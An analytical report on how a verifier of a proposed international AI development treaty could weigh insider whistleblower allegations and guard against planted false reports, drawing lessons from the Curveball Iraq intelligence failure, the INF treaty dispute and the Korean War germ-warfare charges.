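# Assessing insider allegations of AI treaty violations and resisting planted reports

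## What an insider allegation is and how it can be false

An insider allegation is a claim, from someone who knows an AI project through their work, that the project breaks an international agreement. The idea comes from arms control, where states want to know whether others are keeping to agreed limits, and employees see things every day that satellites and inspectors miss. In this report, "the verifier" means the body or state that checks compliance, and "the inspected state" means the party under suspicion and the AI developers under its jurisdiction. Insiders can help the verifier a great deal, but they can also be mistaken, lie, or pass on someone else's lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States government relied on a defector, codenamed Curveball, who had invented an account of mobile biological-weapons laboratories. In the same period, forged papers about a uranium purchase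 from Niger circulated among Western intelligence services.

Suppose an engineer at a large data centre contacts the verifier. Her employer has declared the site and reported that its chips only run existing AI models for customers. She says that in two of the halls the company is training a new model, far bigger than the agreement allows. Her allegation combines five claims: that she works there, that her job lets her see what the chips are doing, that the work is training rather than something permitted, that it is over the limit, and that her employer is hiding it. The verifier has to check each one, because any of them can be wrong even if the rest are right.

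The size of a training run may be the hardest thing for her to judge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass 10^22 in seven hours and 10^24 in about 29 days. An engineer who watched this run for its first two weeks would have seen it pass the threshold for approval but not the threshold for the ban, and she might have no way of knowing whether her employer had approval.

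No agreement that limits AI development and provides for international verification appears to be in force as of December 2026. In June, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still referred to "if and when" one takes effect. The United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue, which was due to meet by November, according to a September report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House and Chinese State Council statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the two governments to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. By November, the plan also included sharing testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). An exchange of views and an incident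 channel do not cap anyone's training runs, so the engineer would have no treaty violation to report, and the rules for people like her exist only as proposals.

### What the proposals offer

Scher and colleagues have drafted their whistleblower protections as treaty text. Article X covers any employee, contractor, official, supplier or researcher who "in good faith" gives "credible information" about an actual, attempted or planned violation. States may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or jail such people, and a non-disclosure agreement that would stop them from reporting is void. The treaty's technical body would run confidential reporting channels, anonymous if the person prefers. Governments would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and help leaving the country. The United States made similar offers during the Cold War and just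 after it. A 1949 law provided for up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

The engineer's protection depends on two qualifying phrases, "good faith", which concerns what she believed, and "credible information", which concerns what she brought. Somebody has to judge both, probably while she waits to hear about asylum. She should keep her protection if she misread what she saw but her information was credible, and lose it if she made the information up. The draft also makes "credible information" the condition for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. That seems a mistake, or at least something the drafters should spell out, since it can be right to shelter a person on evidence too weak to justify entering a foreign data centre.

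The promise to protect a whistleblower's identity is also hard to reconcile with a provision requiring the technical body to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China so that each can do its own verification. On a plain reading, if an engineer in a Chinese data centre described what she saw in two particular halls, the body would have to pass her description to Beijing. Only a few people could have written it, so she might be identified.

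Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, first consider whether an employee can report at all. Encryption and anonymous browsing do not protect her if the state is filming her or has tampered with her computer. So they propose a building near the developer's offices that the verifier physically secures. The inspected state would send relevant employees there at regular intervals, and visits could all last the same time, so that going there does not make anyone stand out. Inside, an employee could read what her employer has declared about her own work and tell the verifier whether it is accurate, within agreed limits on what she may disclose. The advantage is that she does not have to interpret a treaty or even realise that she has seen a violation, because she only has to notice that her team's work differs from what the company declared.

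Paying whistleblowers is more contentious. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggested paying for verified information, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Scher and colleagues mention payment only as a possible addition, and warn that it may look like paying citizens to defect. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could tempt employees to invent allegations, and suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim. That would discourage people who lie for money, but not those who lie for asylum, because asylum has to be granted early to protect anyone. Nor would it deter a state that wants its rival's data centre searched, since it does not care about the reward.

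### How much insiders would catch

Researchers disagree about how effective whistleblower programmes are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective". By 2026 Scher had become more confident and, after cataloguing 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, rated whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best means of finding covert projects. Baker and colleagues agree that the programmes are simple and that states could set them up quickly, without developing new technology. But they call the effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are.

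The optimistic case is that hundreds of people would have to keep quiet about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

A state that meant to cheat could staff the project with a small, loyal group and keep everyone else in the dark, including everyone on the verifier's visiting list. It could also threaten to harm the group's relatives if anyone talked. The verifier has no good way to rule this out, because even a government that shows outsiders its personnel rules cannot prove that it has made no threats in private. If this is right, insider programmes can work in fairly open settings, such as academic research in an open society, but verifiers should not count on them against militaries or secret state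 projects.

The sceptical argument looks stronger for tightly guarded state projects, the case that worries treaty designers most, but insiders would still have some value there. A secret project needs chips, electricity and people to install both, and choosing loyal suppliers and builders is harder than choosing a dozen loyal researchers. Automation will probably help violators, though. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues reply that some humans could remain as managers, builders and maintenance staff. There may therefore still be insiders who could report a violation, but fewer of them will understand what the chips are computing.

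All of this concerns whether people who know of a violation will speak. False reports have had much less attention. Scher puts whistleblowers among the mechanisms with little risk of co-option. That is reasonable for the kinds of misuse Scher has in mind, such as repression and surveillance, but a rival can also misuse a reporting channel by submitting false reports. The secrecy and intimidation that sceptics point to hold back people who really work on a hidden project, but not outsiders who invent stories about it or foreign intelligence services. So in a more closed setting, a larger share of the reports received is likely to be false.

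### Five kinds of report

The engineer's report could be any of the following.

| Kind of report | What is happening in the two halls | What the engineer believes |
|---|---|---|
| True | A training run over the limit | Her report is accurate |
| Honestly mistaken | Permitted work that looks like a banned run | Her report is accurate |
| Exaggerated | A smaller breach than she describes | The core is true, and she knows she has added to it |
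| Fabricated for personal gain | Nothing of the kind | Her report is false |
| Planted | Nothing of the kind, or something harmless that a rival has dressed up | Either, depending on whether she is in on it |

Honest mistakes are easy to make because the same chips do permitted and forbidden work. With the methods of 2025, training a model moves far more data between chips than running a finished one does, so an engineer who sees heavy traffic between chips can reasonably suspect training. The traffic isn't proof, because companies also use these chips for computing unrelated to AI. She could also have every fact right but misunderstand the rule. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can change which research is prohibited as the field changes, and an employee may be relying on an outdated version.

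Exaggerating a real violation can lead the verifier to dismiss it. Suppose the company's run somewhat exceeds its approved size, and the engineer, afraid that nobody will care, calls it a secret superintelligence project. When the verifier finds no such project, it may dismiss the overrun as well.

A fabricator is a source who knowingly invents information, for money, asylum, revenge or a cause. Motive alone does not identify a fabricator, because a truthful whistleblower may need asylum just as badly, or may resent an employer for something it actually did.

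A planted report is a false allegation that a state or organisation deliberately feeds to the verifier, directly or through someone else. It differs from private invention in the resources behind it. A lone fabricator has only what they know and can look up, while an intelligence service can add forged documents or a second witness who seems unconnected to the first, and can time the report to arrive just before a vote on sanctions. The service can also deceive an honest person into making the report. If a rival's agent, posing as a colleague, shows the engineer convincing false training logs, she will report them sincerely, and no test of her honesty will reveal that they are false.

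### The two errors

The verifier can act on a false report or dismiss a true one, and the costs fall on different people.

When a verifier acts on a false report, the inspected state is harmed first. Foreign inspectors enter a site full of commercial secrets, and possibly military ones, and find nothing. The response could also go beyond an inspection. Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft would allow a party with "credible evidence" of a prohibited superintelligence project to sabotage or seize the chips, or to destroy them by military force, as a last resort. Doing so on a false report would harm the people who work in the data centre and live near it. The verifier would be harmed too, because after one public failure governments will be slower to believe the next report.

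Dismissing a true report harms the states that kept to their own limits while a rival went on training. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger of superintelligence, it harms everyone else too. In the short run, the engineer may be worse off than anybody, because she took the risk of reporting and her protection depends on being found credible. Part of the value of whistleblowing is deterrence, since a government that expects leaks has less reason to cheat. That deterrence is lost once her colleagues see the report dismissed and stop expecting anyone to listen.

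If the verifier demands more evidence before acting, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations. Only better testing of reports reduces both errors. Accusers will favor a low standard of evidence, and the accused will favor a high one. People who think a single missed violation could lead to human extinction will understandably want a very low standard, but that also makes it easier to plant a report, because weak evidence will be enough to trigger action.

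It makes sense for the verifier to begin that testing with the engineer herself, checking who she is, what her job let her see, what she wants, and whether her earlier reports held up. This is source validation, and it has to stay separate from the question of whether her story is plausible, since a competent liar will tell a plausible one. The verifier then checks the provenance of any documents, meaning where they came from and who has held them since. Next it looks for corroboration, which is evidence that does not derive from her, such as electricity records or chip purchases. It then estimates how probable the allegation is and decides whether to act. Much of the early work is cheap, and the verifier can do it without alerting the inspected state, whereas an inspection is expensive and public, and may reveal to the employer who talked. The verifier will sometimes have to depart from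 this order. For example, if the engineer reports that the run will finish on Friday, the verifier may have to decide before it has finished checking the documents.

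## How Curveball's false account became a main finding

American intelligence agencies skipped most of that testing with Curveball. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, whose reports reached the United States through German intelligence, which did not let American officers question him until a year after the invasion. A verifier could easily end up in the same position if one party to an AI agreement passes on an engineer's claims but refuses to produce the engineer. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush appointed to find out how US agencies had got Iraq's weapons so wrong, named reliance on Curveball as the main reason they misjudged its biological weapons. *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) described the case as the centrepiece of the commission's report.

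### What he said and how it reached Washington

Curveball flew to Munich in November 1999 on a tourist visa and applied for asylum, telling immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (Los Angeles Times, 2005), which drew on interviews with about 30 current and former officials, reports that he changed his story at a refugee centre near Nuremberg. He now told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team fitting out trucks to brew germs for weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, summarised his claim as seven mobile plants at six sites, three of them already producing. A government project to treat crop seed supposedly served as cover. Curveball said he had helped assemble one plant in 1997 at Djerf al Nadaf, a cluster of warehouses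 outside Baghdad. He helped the Germans build a scale model of the site, which showed trucks entering and leaving at either end of a building.

The BND questioned Curveball from January 2000 to September 2001, usually through an Arabic interpreter, though he also spoke some English and was learning German. It wrote its summaries in German, and a US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) team in Munich translated them into English and wrote summaries of its own. The DIA then sent almost 100 reports to other US agencies, and the analysts who read them in Washington had never heard him answer questions.

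Five BND officials later told the newspaper that the Americans had inflated Curveball's claims, and he never said he had made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. The two sides disagree most sharply about a 1998 accident that supposedly killed 12 technicians. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that an eyewitness had been at the site, and Powell's chief of staff recalled CIA officials saying the source had been injured. The BND supervisor said Curveball had only heard rumours of the accident. The commission, which did not interview the Germans, reported that he claimed to have been there.

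The BND officials had an obvious interest in blaming the Americans. Robin Butler, who led a British inquiry, blamed the BND. He said its incomplete reports led Britain to assume that the trucks could make weapons-grade germs, when Curveball had described only a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs. The interview transcripts might settle the matter. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) says the CIA asked for them in January 2003, but the Germans refused.

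### The agency that called itself a conduit

The DIA's human intelligence branch did not check whether Curveball was telling the truth. One of its officials told the commission that the branch was only a "conduit" for his reports, and that validating a source was the analysts' job. If analysts found the information credible, the branch considered the source validated.

The commission called this a major failure. Analysts can check whether an account is consistent, technically plausible and in keeping with the access the source claims. The people who collect the information have to check whether the source really has that access, what he wants, and whether a hostile service controls him, because analysts cannot learn these things from the account. In a January 2005 memo, the DIA's director still said the agency's judgment of Curveball rested on evaluations of his reporting and on outside assessments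 (Jacoby (2005), in *CURVEBALL Background*), neither of which was a check on the man himself.

The DIA had an excuse, because the Germans said that Curveball hated Americans and would not speak to them, and the most damaging evidence, his personnel file, was in a storeroom in Baghdad. But the CIA routinely assesses sources it cannot meet, and some evidence was within reach. In May 2000 the BND let a doctor working for the CIA take a blood sample, to see whether the accident had exposed Curveball to germs. The BND introduced the doctor as a German. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had said that Americans could not meet him partly because he didn't speak English.

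By early 2001 the BND was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. After he got asylum later that year, he largely stopped cooperating. This doesn't prove he was lying, since truthful defectors also drink and quarrel with their handlers. The false claim about his English was more telling, because it should have made the Americans wonder what other second-hand information was wrong.

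Germany's BND may already have found a better check on Curveball's story in his former boss, who could have exposed him. DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel* reports that in 2011 Curveball said the BND had confronted him with a denial from this boss, that he had then gone back on his story, and that the BND had still taken him seriously. This needs confirming, because Curveball had just admitted to lying.

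### Judging the story by its fit

The CIA's weapons analysts checked Curveball's story, though not Curveball himself. In early 2000 they compared it with older reports and satellite images and found nothing obviously wrong. Their suspicion of Iraq was reasonable. In 1995 Iraq had admitted making about 30,000 litres of germ agents before the 1991 Gulf War, much more than US intelligence had estimated. UN inspectors had long suspected that some production was mobile, and had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation".

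The technical detail in his reports also impressed the analysts. In a commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, Milton Leitenberg pointed out two accounts of one test of Curveball's design. A December 2002 CIA summary reported that US contractors had confirmed and replicated the design, adding "it works". John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, later wrote more cautiously that an independent laboratory had assessed the processes as workable. Either result shows that such a plant could exist. But a trained chemical engineer can design a workable plant without having seen one, so the test is little evidence of whether Iraq had built any.

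The analysts also had evidence against the story. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images of Djerf al Nadaf showed a wall across the route that the trucks supposedly took. The analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so the idea was not absurd, but it needed testing. Instead, the analysts used deception to explain whatever did not fit. In one memo to a senior policymaker, the CIA acknowledged that UN inspectors had searched for mobile plants for years without success, but took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well, which meant that no failed search could count as evidence against Curveball's account.

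In April 2002, British intelligence told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said because of the technical detail, but that it had noticed inconsistencies and considered some of his behaviour typical of fabricators. The CIA's analysts saw the message and remained confident in him.

The argument came to a head on December 19, 2002, at a meeting that McLaughlin's executive assistant called. The head of the CIA operations group responsible for Germany argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The chief analyst replied that his reporting was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. In one of these disputes, a participant told the Los Angeles Times, the analyst said she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and the group chief replied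 that Curveball had got them there too. The objection was right, because finding a detail on a public website does not corroborate Curveball if he could have read it there himself. The assistant nevertheless sided with the analyst, who he thought knew the case best.

### Three more sources with one report each

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal judgment, on Iraq's weapons. It attributed its information about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the plants, and three other people had supplied one each.

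Another asylum seeker said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable germ-weapon facilities, but in October 2003 he flatly contradicted this. CIA analysts asked the DIA why he had changed his account. The DIA never explained, and it never withdrew or corrected the original report. Another source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, but most of what the commission wrote about him remains classified.

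The remaining source came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The source told the DIA in February 2002 that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May the DIA issued a notice saying so. But the DIA did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so an analyst who opened the report had to remember the notice and recognise that it concerned the same man.

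By July the agencies were using his report again. It went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the material came from this source. *America's Chalabi Legacy* (Parry, 2015) quotes the Senate Intelligence Committee as saying that five CIA assessments also cited him and that the CIA's notice had accused the exile group of coaching him.

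The Los Angeles Times called all three frauds. The evidence is strong for the exile group's source and weaker for the others. When the Iraq Survey Group followed up the other pre-war sources, it reported only that it could not corroborate them and believed they had left Iraq. Even if one of them was sincere, three single reports were weak support for a "high confidence" judgment.

American and German officials also took reassurance from each other. BND officers said their US colleagues kept telling them that three or four sources backed Curveball up. McLaughlin said he was confident partly because the Germans had allowed the United States to cite the information publicly, which seemed to imply that they trusted it.

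### How the caveats disappeared

In December 2000 an intelligence report based on Curveball said that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that the agencies could not confirm this. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts were writing that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had mobile production. The October 2002 estimate said with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and it reached Congress days before the vote to authorise force.

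Jacoby confirms that Curveball had given no new information since September 2001. However, the mood in Washington had changed after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. The Los Angeles Times also reported that analysts had calculated the most that seven plants could produce by running non-stop for six months. Curveball said he had seen only one of the seven, so the figure rested mainly on plants he knew about second-hand.

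The estimate called Curveball "credible". Analysts apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but a member of Congress would naturally have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy. Readers were not told that the agencies had never questioned him or that his handlers found him hard to manage. The error also spread to subjects he had not discussed. An analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested on confidence about its biological weapons, the Los Angeles Times reported in April 2005.

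### The warnings that did not reach Powell

Tyler Drumheller, who ran CIA operations in Europe, had lunch with the BND's Washington representative in the early autumn of 2002 and asked for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the representative said Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and was probably a fabricator, and that the BND would deny all this if pressed. Drumheller told three CIA offices but did not think the warning very important at the time because he assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence for the mobile plants.

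More doubts followed in December, when the group chief wrote that Curveball had been more helpful when he needed resettlement and might have been embellishing. On January 27, 2003, the CIA's station in Germany cabled that no one had been able to verify his information, and urged headquarters to think hard before using it. Drumheller says he cut the material from a draft of Powell's speech, warned McLaughlin in person, and raised his concerns again with Tenet by phone the night before Powell spoke.

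McLaughlin denied this in an April 2005 statement. He said that he had no memory of the conversation, that his calendar showed no such meeting, and that he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known. Tenet agreed that there had been a phone call but said Curveball did not come up. According to Prados, Tenet added in a later memoir that the German representative denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify.

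Drumheller's version has some support, because the group chief and James Pavitt, then head of CIA operations, both remembered hearing about the conversation with McLaughlin around the time of the speech. But McLaughlin fairly asks why nobody wrote up the German warning as a formal notice, or objected when the CIA went on using Curveball for months afterwards. The commission noticed that the criticism became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. Drumheller probably did raise doubts, though perhaps less forcefully than he remembered. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed these doubts on to Powell, who said he had pressed the agency hard about the mobile laboratories and it had stood by its claims.

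Even the mildest version of the German warning would have mattered to Powell. The estimate cited multiple sources, but the service that handled Curveball was saying there was only one and it could not vouch for him.

### What inspectors found before the war

UN inspectors searched Djerf al Nadaf on February 8, 2003, three days after Powell's speech, according to the Los Angeles Times. Rocco Casagrande, an American microbiologist, took samples from the floor, the walls and a discarded shower basin. Tests found no trace of germ agents. That result was weak evidence on its own, because the supposed accident was more than four years old and someone could have cleaned the building. The layout was stronger evidence against Curveball's account, because the building had no garage doors where he had described trucks driving in and out, and a solid six-foot wall surrounded most of it.

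UN statements from the time confirm that inspectors visited Djerf al Nadaf and other places in Curveball's account. A statement the IAEA (2003) published in late February records an inspection of the state seed company at Djerf al Nadaf. *UN biological weapons teams carry out more inspections in Iraq* (2003) describes a visit to the Mosul railway station, where Curveball had said there was a plant on rails. On March 7 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that searches had found no evidence of mobile biological production. The US had not changed its assessment when the invasion began about two weeks later.

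The Iraq Survey Group went back to Djerf al Nadaf six times after the invasion. It found unbroken sheet metal at the ends of the building, with no sign that there had ever been doors. It also established that the outside walls were standing by 1997, when the plant was supposedly there. It acknowledged, however, that people had altered the inside of the building since then and might have made other changes it could not detect.

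### The trailers and the recall

In April and May 2003, coalition forces found two trailers carrying tanks and pipework in northern Iraq. Officials showed Curveball photographs of the trailers, and he said some of the parts resembled equipment he had installed. Within weeks the CIA and the DIA declared in a published paper that the trailers were germ-weapon plants, and President Bush said, "We found the weapons of mass destruction."

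Asking Curveball whether he recognised the equipment was a poor test, because he had a strong incentive to say he did. The Iraq Survey Group used a better test, listing eleven features that a fermentor, a vessel for growing germs, must have. These included a way to sterilise the system, a stirrer, a sterile air supply and process controls. The more complete trailer had none of the eleven, and adding ten of them would have required major changes. Investigators also found aluminium hydroxide, a by-product of making hydrogen from aluminium, in the reactor, and Iraqi contracts describing hydrogen generators for artillery units that used weather balloons. They concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen.

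Meanwhile, investigators in Baghdad were looking into Curveball's past. He had worked at the engineering centre he named, and he knew about the seed project, which helps explain why so many of his details checked out. But he had been a low-level trainee, not a project manager, and the centre had fired him in 1995, just when he said the secret programme began. The people he named as its designers did not know who he was. Travel records that the CIA obtained by January 2004 placed him outside Iraq during the 1998 accident.

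CIA managers were slow to accept this. One analyst who argued in late 2003 that Curveball had lied had to leave the weapons centre. In March 2004 the Germans finally let a CIA officer question Curveball, who could not explain the wall and eventually stopped answering. A CIA memo on the interviews called his story well rehearsed and his claimed access fabricated. But it also said that the trailers could produce biological agents after "minor" modifications, which is hard to reconcile with the survey group's list. In May the CIA formally recalled the reports, after taking more than a month to find them all.

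### Why he lied, and whether anyone sent him

CIA officials thought Curveball's motive was asylum. He gave a different motive in 2011, when he admitted to the Guardian that he had made up the trucks and secret factories to help bring down Saddam Hussein. "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," he said (reprinted by Common Dreams, 2011). He repeated the admission to the BBC the next year, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012).

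The asylum explanation fits his behaviour better, because he became less helpful once he could stay in Germany, even though Saddam Hussein was still in power. Wanting to topple a dictator is also a more flattering motive to confess to after the dictator has gone. Still, he may have wanted both asylum and Saddam's fall. He was also inconsistent about whether he had lied. His German handlers said in 2005 that he still insisted his story was true.

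Either motive makes him a fabricator, but calling his account a planted report would require evidence that someone else was behind it. Suspicion fell on the Iraqi National Congress, partly because Curveball said that his brother had worked as a bodyguard for Chalabi. In another commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg hypothesized about how the idea of mobile laboratories might have reached Chalabi and then informants. In its 2004 memo, the CIA did not rule out coaching, but its post-war investigations found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed Curveball, and no evidence has emerged that a state did.

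The one report from the exile group's own source comes much closer to being a planted report, if the CIA was right that the group had coached him. It did little damage by itself, but it made Curveball's account look independently confirmed.

| Failure | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| The DIA sent out almost 100 reports without validating Curveball | Confirm his job, dates of employment and whereabouts, starting with former colleagues outside Iraq |
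| Washington relied on translated summaries of his interviews | Obtain the transcripts and put follow-up questions to him directly |
| Analysts treated a workable design as evidence that Iraq had built it | Ask what he knew that a chemical engineer could not have worked out or looked up |
| Analysts explained away the wall at Djerf al Nadaf | Decide beforehand what would count against the story, then compare satellite images from different dates |
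| The estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources" | State how many reports came from each source and whether anyone had questioned that source's honesty |
| A known fabricator's report came back into use | Recall the report itself and alert everyone who had cited it |
| "Suggests" became "has" without new information from Curveball | Require new evidence for any increase in confidence |
| Doubts about Curveball did not reach Powell | Send a written warning to everyone using his reports, including the speechwriters |
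| The UN searches did not change the US assessment | Agree before an inspection which findings would reopen the case |
| Officials used Curveball's reaction to photographs to support their view of the trailers | Have fermentation specialists examine the equipment before publishing a conclusion |

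## Working out who would gain from a false allegation

The exile group behind one of the reports that seemed to confirm Curveball's story wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. An analyst who kept that in mind would have looked harder at the report's source. A verifier who receives a report of a secret training run can likewise ask who would gain if people acted on it. The answer suggests how much effort a rival might have put into faking the report, but it doesn't settle whether the report is true, because true reports also help somebody.

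### What a planted report can achieve

If a rival government wrote the engineer's story about the two halls, it may simply want an inspection. Inspectors who walk through the site could learn how the company arranges its chips and trains its models, and the rival may have people on the team or a right to see the findings. Even if the inspectors learn nothing secret, the company may have to stop work during the inspection.

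The rival may instead want to damage the company's reputation. Customers and investors can leave as soon as the accusation becomes public, before anyone has checked it.

An accusation can also help the accuser justify leaving a treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in August 2019 it withdrew. A senior Russian security official said Washington had only wanted to remove legal obstacles to new weapons. But CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts Russia's denials as disinformation, and NATO's foreign ministers formally agreed that Russia was in breach. The accusation was probably true even though the accuser later withdrew, so a withdrawal is poor evidence that an allegation was planted.

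Someone who plants a false report may only want to waste the verifier's time. Ten detailed reports about ten data centres would keep a small staff busy for months, and the real violation might be at an eleventh. False reports also hurt honest insiders, because a verifier who has received three reports from invented engineers will be less willing to listen to a real one. This benefits any government that is hiding a violation.

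That gives the inspected state a motive to plant a claim against itself. It could send a fake engineer to report a violation at a site it knows is clean, let the inspectors in and complain loudly when they find nothing. The verifier would have used up an inspection and some of its credibility, and the state would have learned what sort of report triggers an inspection. A later, true report about another site would then look like another false alarm. This worry is theoretical, and none of the cases below is an example of it, but it means the verifier can't assume the accused state is the victim of a false report.

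### A simple model

Let *q* be the chance that a planted report works and *G* what the planter gains if it does. Let *d* be the chance that someone identifies the planter and *L* what the planter then loses. Planting pays when

*qG* > *dL*

Suppose that *q* = 0.3, and that *G* = 10 and *L* = 20 in the same unit. The expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If *d* = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the planter gains 1 on average. If *d* = 0.2, the expected loss is 4, so the planter loses 1 on average. The planter breaks even at *d* = 0.15.

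The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the verifier can deter planting in more than one way. Tracing a false report to an intelligence service is hard, but the verifier can more easily lower *q* by testing reports better. If *q* falls to 0.15 while *d*, the chance of catching the planter, stays at 0.1, the expected gain is 1.5 and the expected loss is 2, so planting is no longer worthwhile.

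The model leaves out intermediaries and timing. A state can plant an allegation through an exile group, a friendly journalist or an honest engineer whom it has fooled. If that cuts *d* to 0.05, the planter is 2 ahead. The gain may come within weeks and the exposure decades later, when the officials responsible have retired.

The chance of success also depends on the planter's aim. A planter who wants an inspection has to convince the verifier, but one who wants to waste the verifier's time only has to get the report read. A modest aim with *q* = 0.9 and *G* = 3 has an expected gain of 2.7, nearly as much as the ambitious one.

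A government that makes a false charge in its own name has *d* = 1, so with the other numbers unchanged, it gains from the charge only if *L* is below 3. Governments do make such charges, which suggests that they expect a small penalty.

### The Korean War germ-warfare charges

On February 22, 1952, North Korea's foreign minister accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague and cholera. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, backed the charge two days later, and by March 8 he was saying that 448 American aircraft had dropped germ-carrying insects over north-east China in less than a week. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) reports that the charges took up a quarter of Soviet media coverage between mid-March and mid-April, and that millions of people marched in protest.

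The accusers had photographs of insects and containers, confessions from insiders (captured American airmen who said they had dropped the germs), and a 669-page report from an international commission under Joseph Needham, a distinguished British biochemist. Past events also made the accusation more plausible. Japan had used germ weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States had given the Japanese officers responsible immunity in exchange for their data.

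American officials denied the allegations and asked for a Red Cross investigation. China and North Korea refused to admit either the Red Cross or the World Health Organization, saying neither was free of political influence. Needham's commission did no fieldwork. When a reporter asked Needham what proof he had of a plague sample's origin, he answered, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists." The airmen's confessions were no stronger as evidence. Leitenberg, in an article published alongside Weathersby in *Deceiving the Deceivers*, counts about 25. They contained much technical detail, but also phrases identical to those in the Chinese press. All the airmen withdrew their confessions once they were home.

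In January 1998 a Japanese newspaper published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents. In one, a former Soviet adviser says North Koreans, with Soviet help, created false areas of infection to show visiting delegations. In another, the security chief Lavrentii Beria reports that two prisoners sentenced to death had been deliberately infected. A message to Mao Zedong in May 1953, two months after Stalin died, states that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious".

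The documents' provenance is weak. Someone copied them by hand in a closed Moscow archive and typed them up, so they have no stamps, signatures or file numbers. Beria was also collecting testimony to ruin a rival, and Soviet security officers were accustomed to extracting false statements. Qu Aiguo, a Chinese military historian, raised both objections in 2008, and *On the Biological Warfare “Hoax” Thesis*, a defence of the original charges, also emphasizes how the papers left the archive. Weathersby thought the documents were genuine because their contents were too interwoven to forge easily and fitted other records, and because Moscow had acted on them. It sacked its ambassador to North Korea, and the campaign stopped that spring.

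Later evidence has strengthened her case. In 2010 a Russian archive published the full text of the earliest document, a telegram from Mao to Stalin. Two more archive records, which Leitenberg obtained in 2016, confirm that the Soviet leadership met on April 24, 1953, with the matter on its agenda, as the typed copies say. The records don't confirm every word of the testimony.

The best support comes from Wu Zhili, who ran the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea. In a memoir found after he died in 2008, he called the affair a "false alarm". His laboratory had found no dangerous bacteria on the insects, and when he reported this, his commander called him an American agent. Later, he wrote, an assistant spent five days fetching two tubes of plague culture so there would be something to show. Wu had nothing to gain from this story and did not publish it while he was alive. Official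 Chinese and North Korean sources still maintain the charges.

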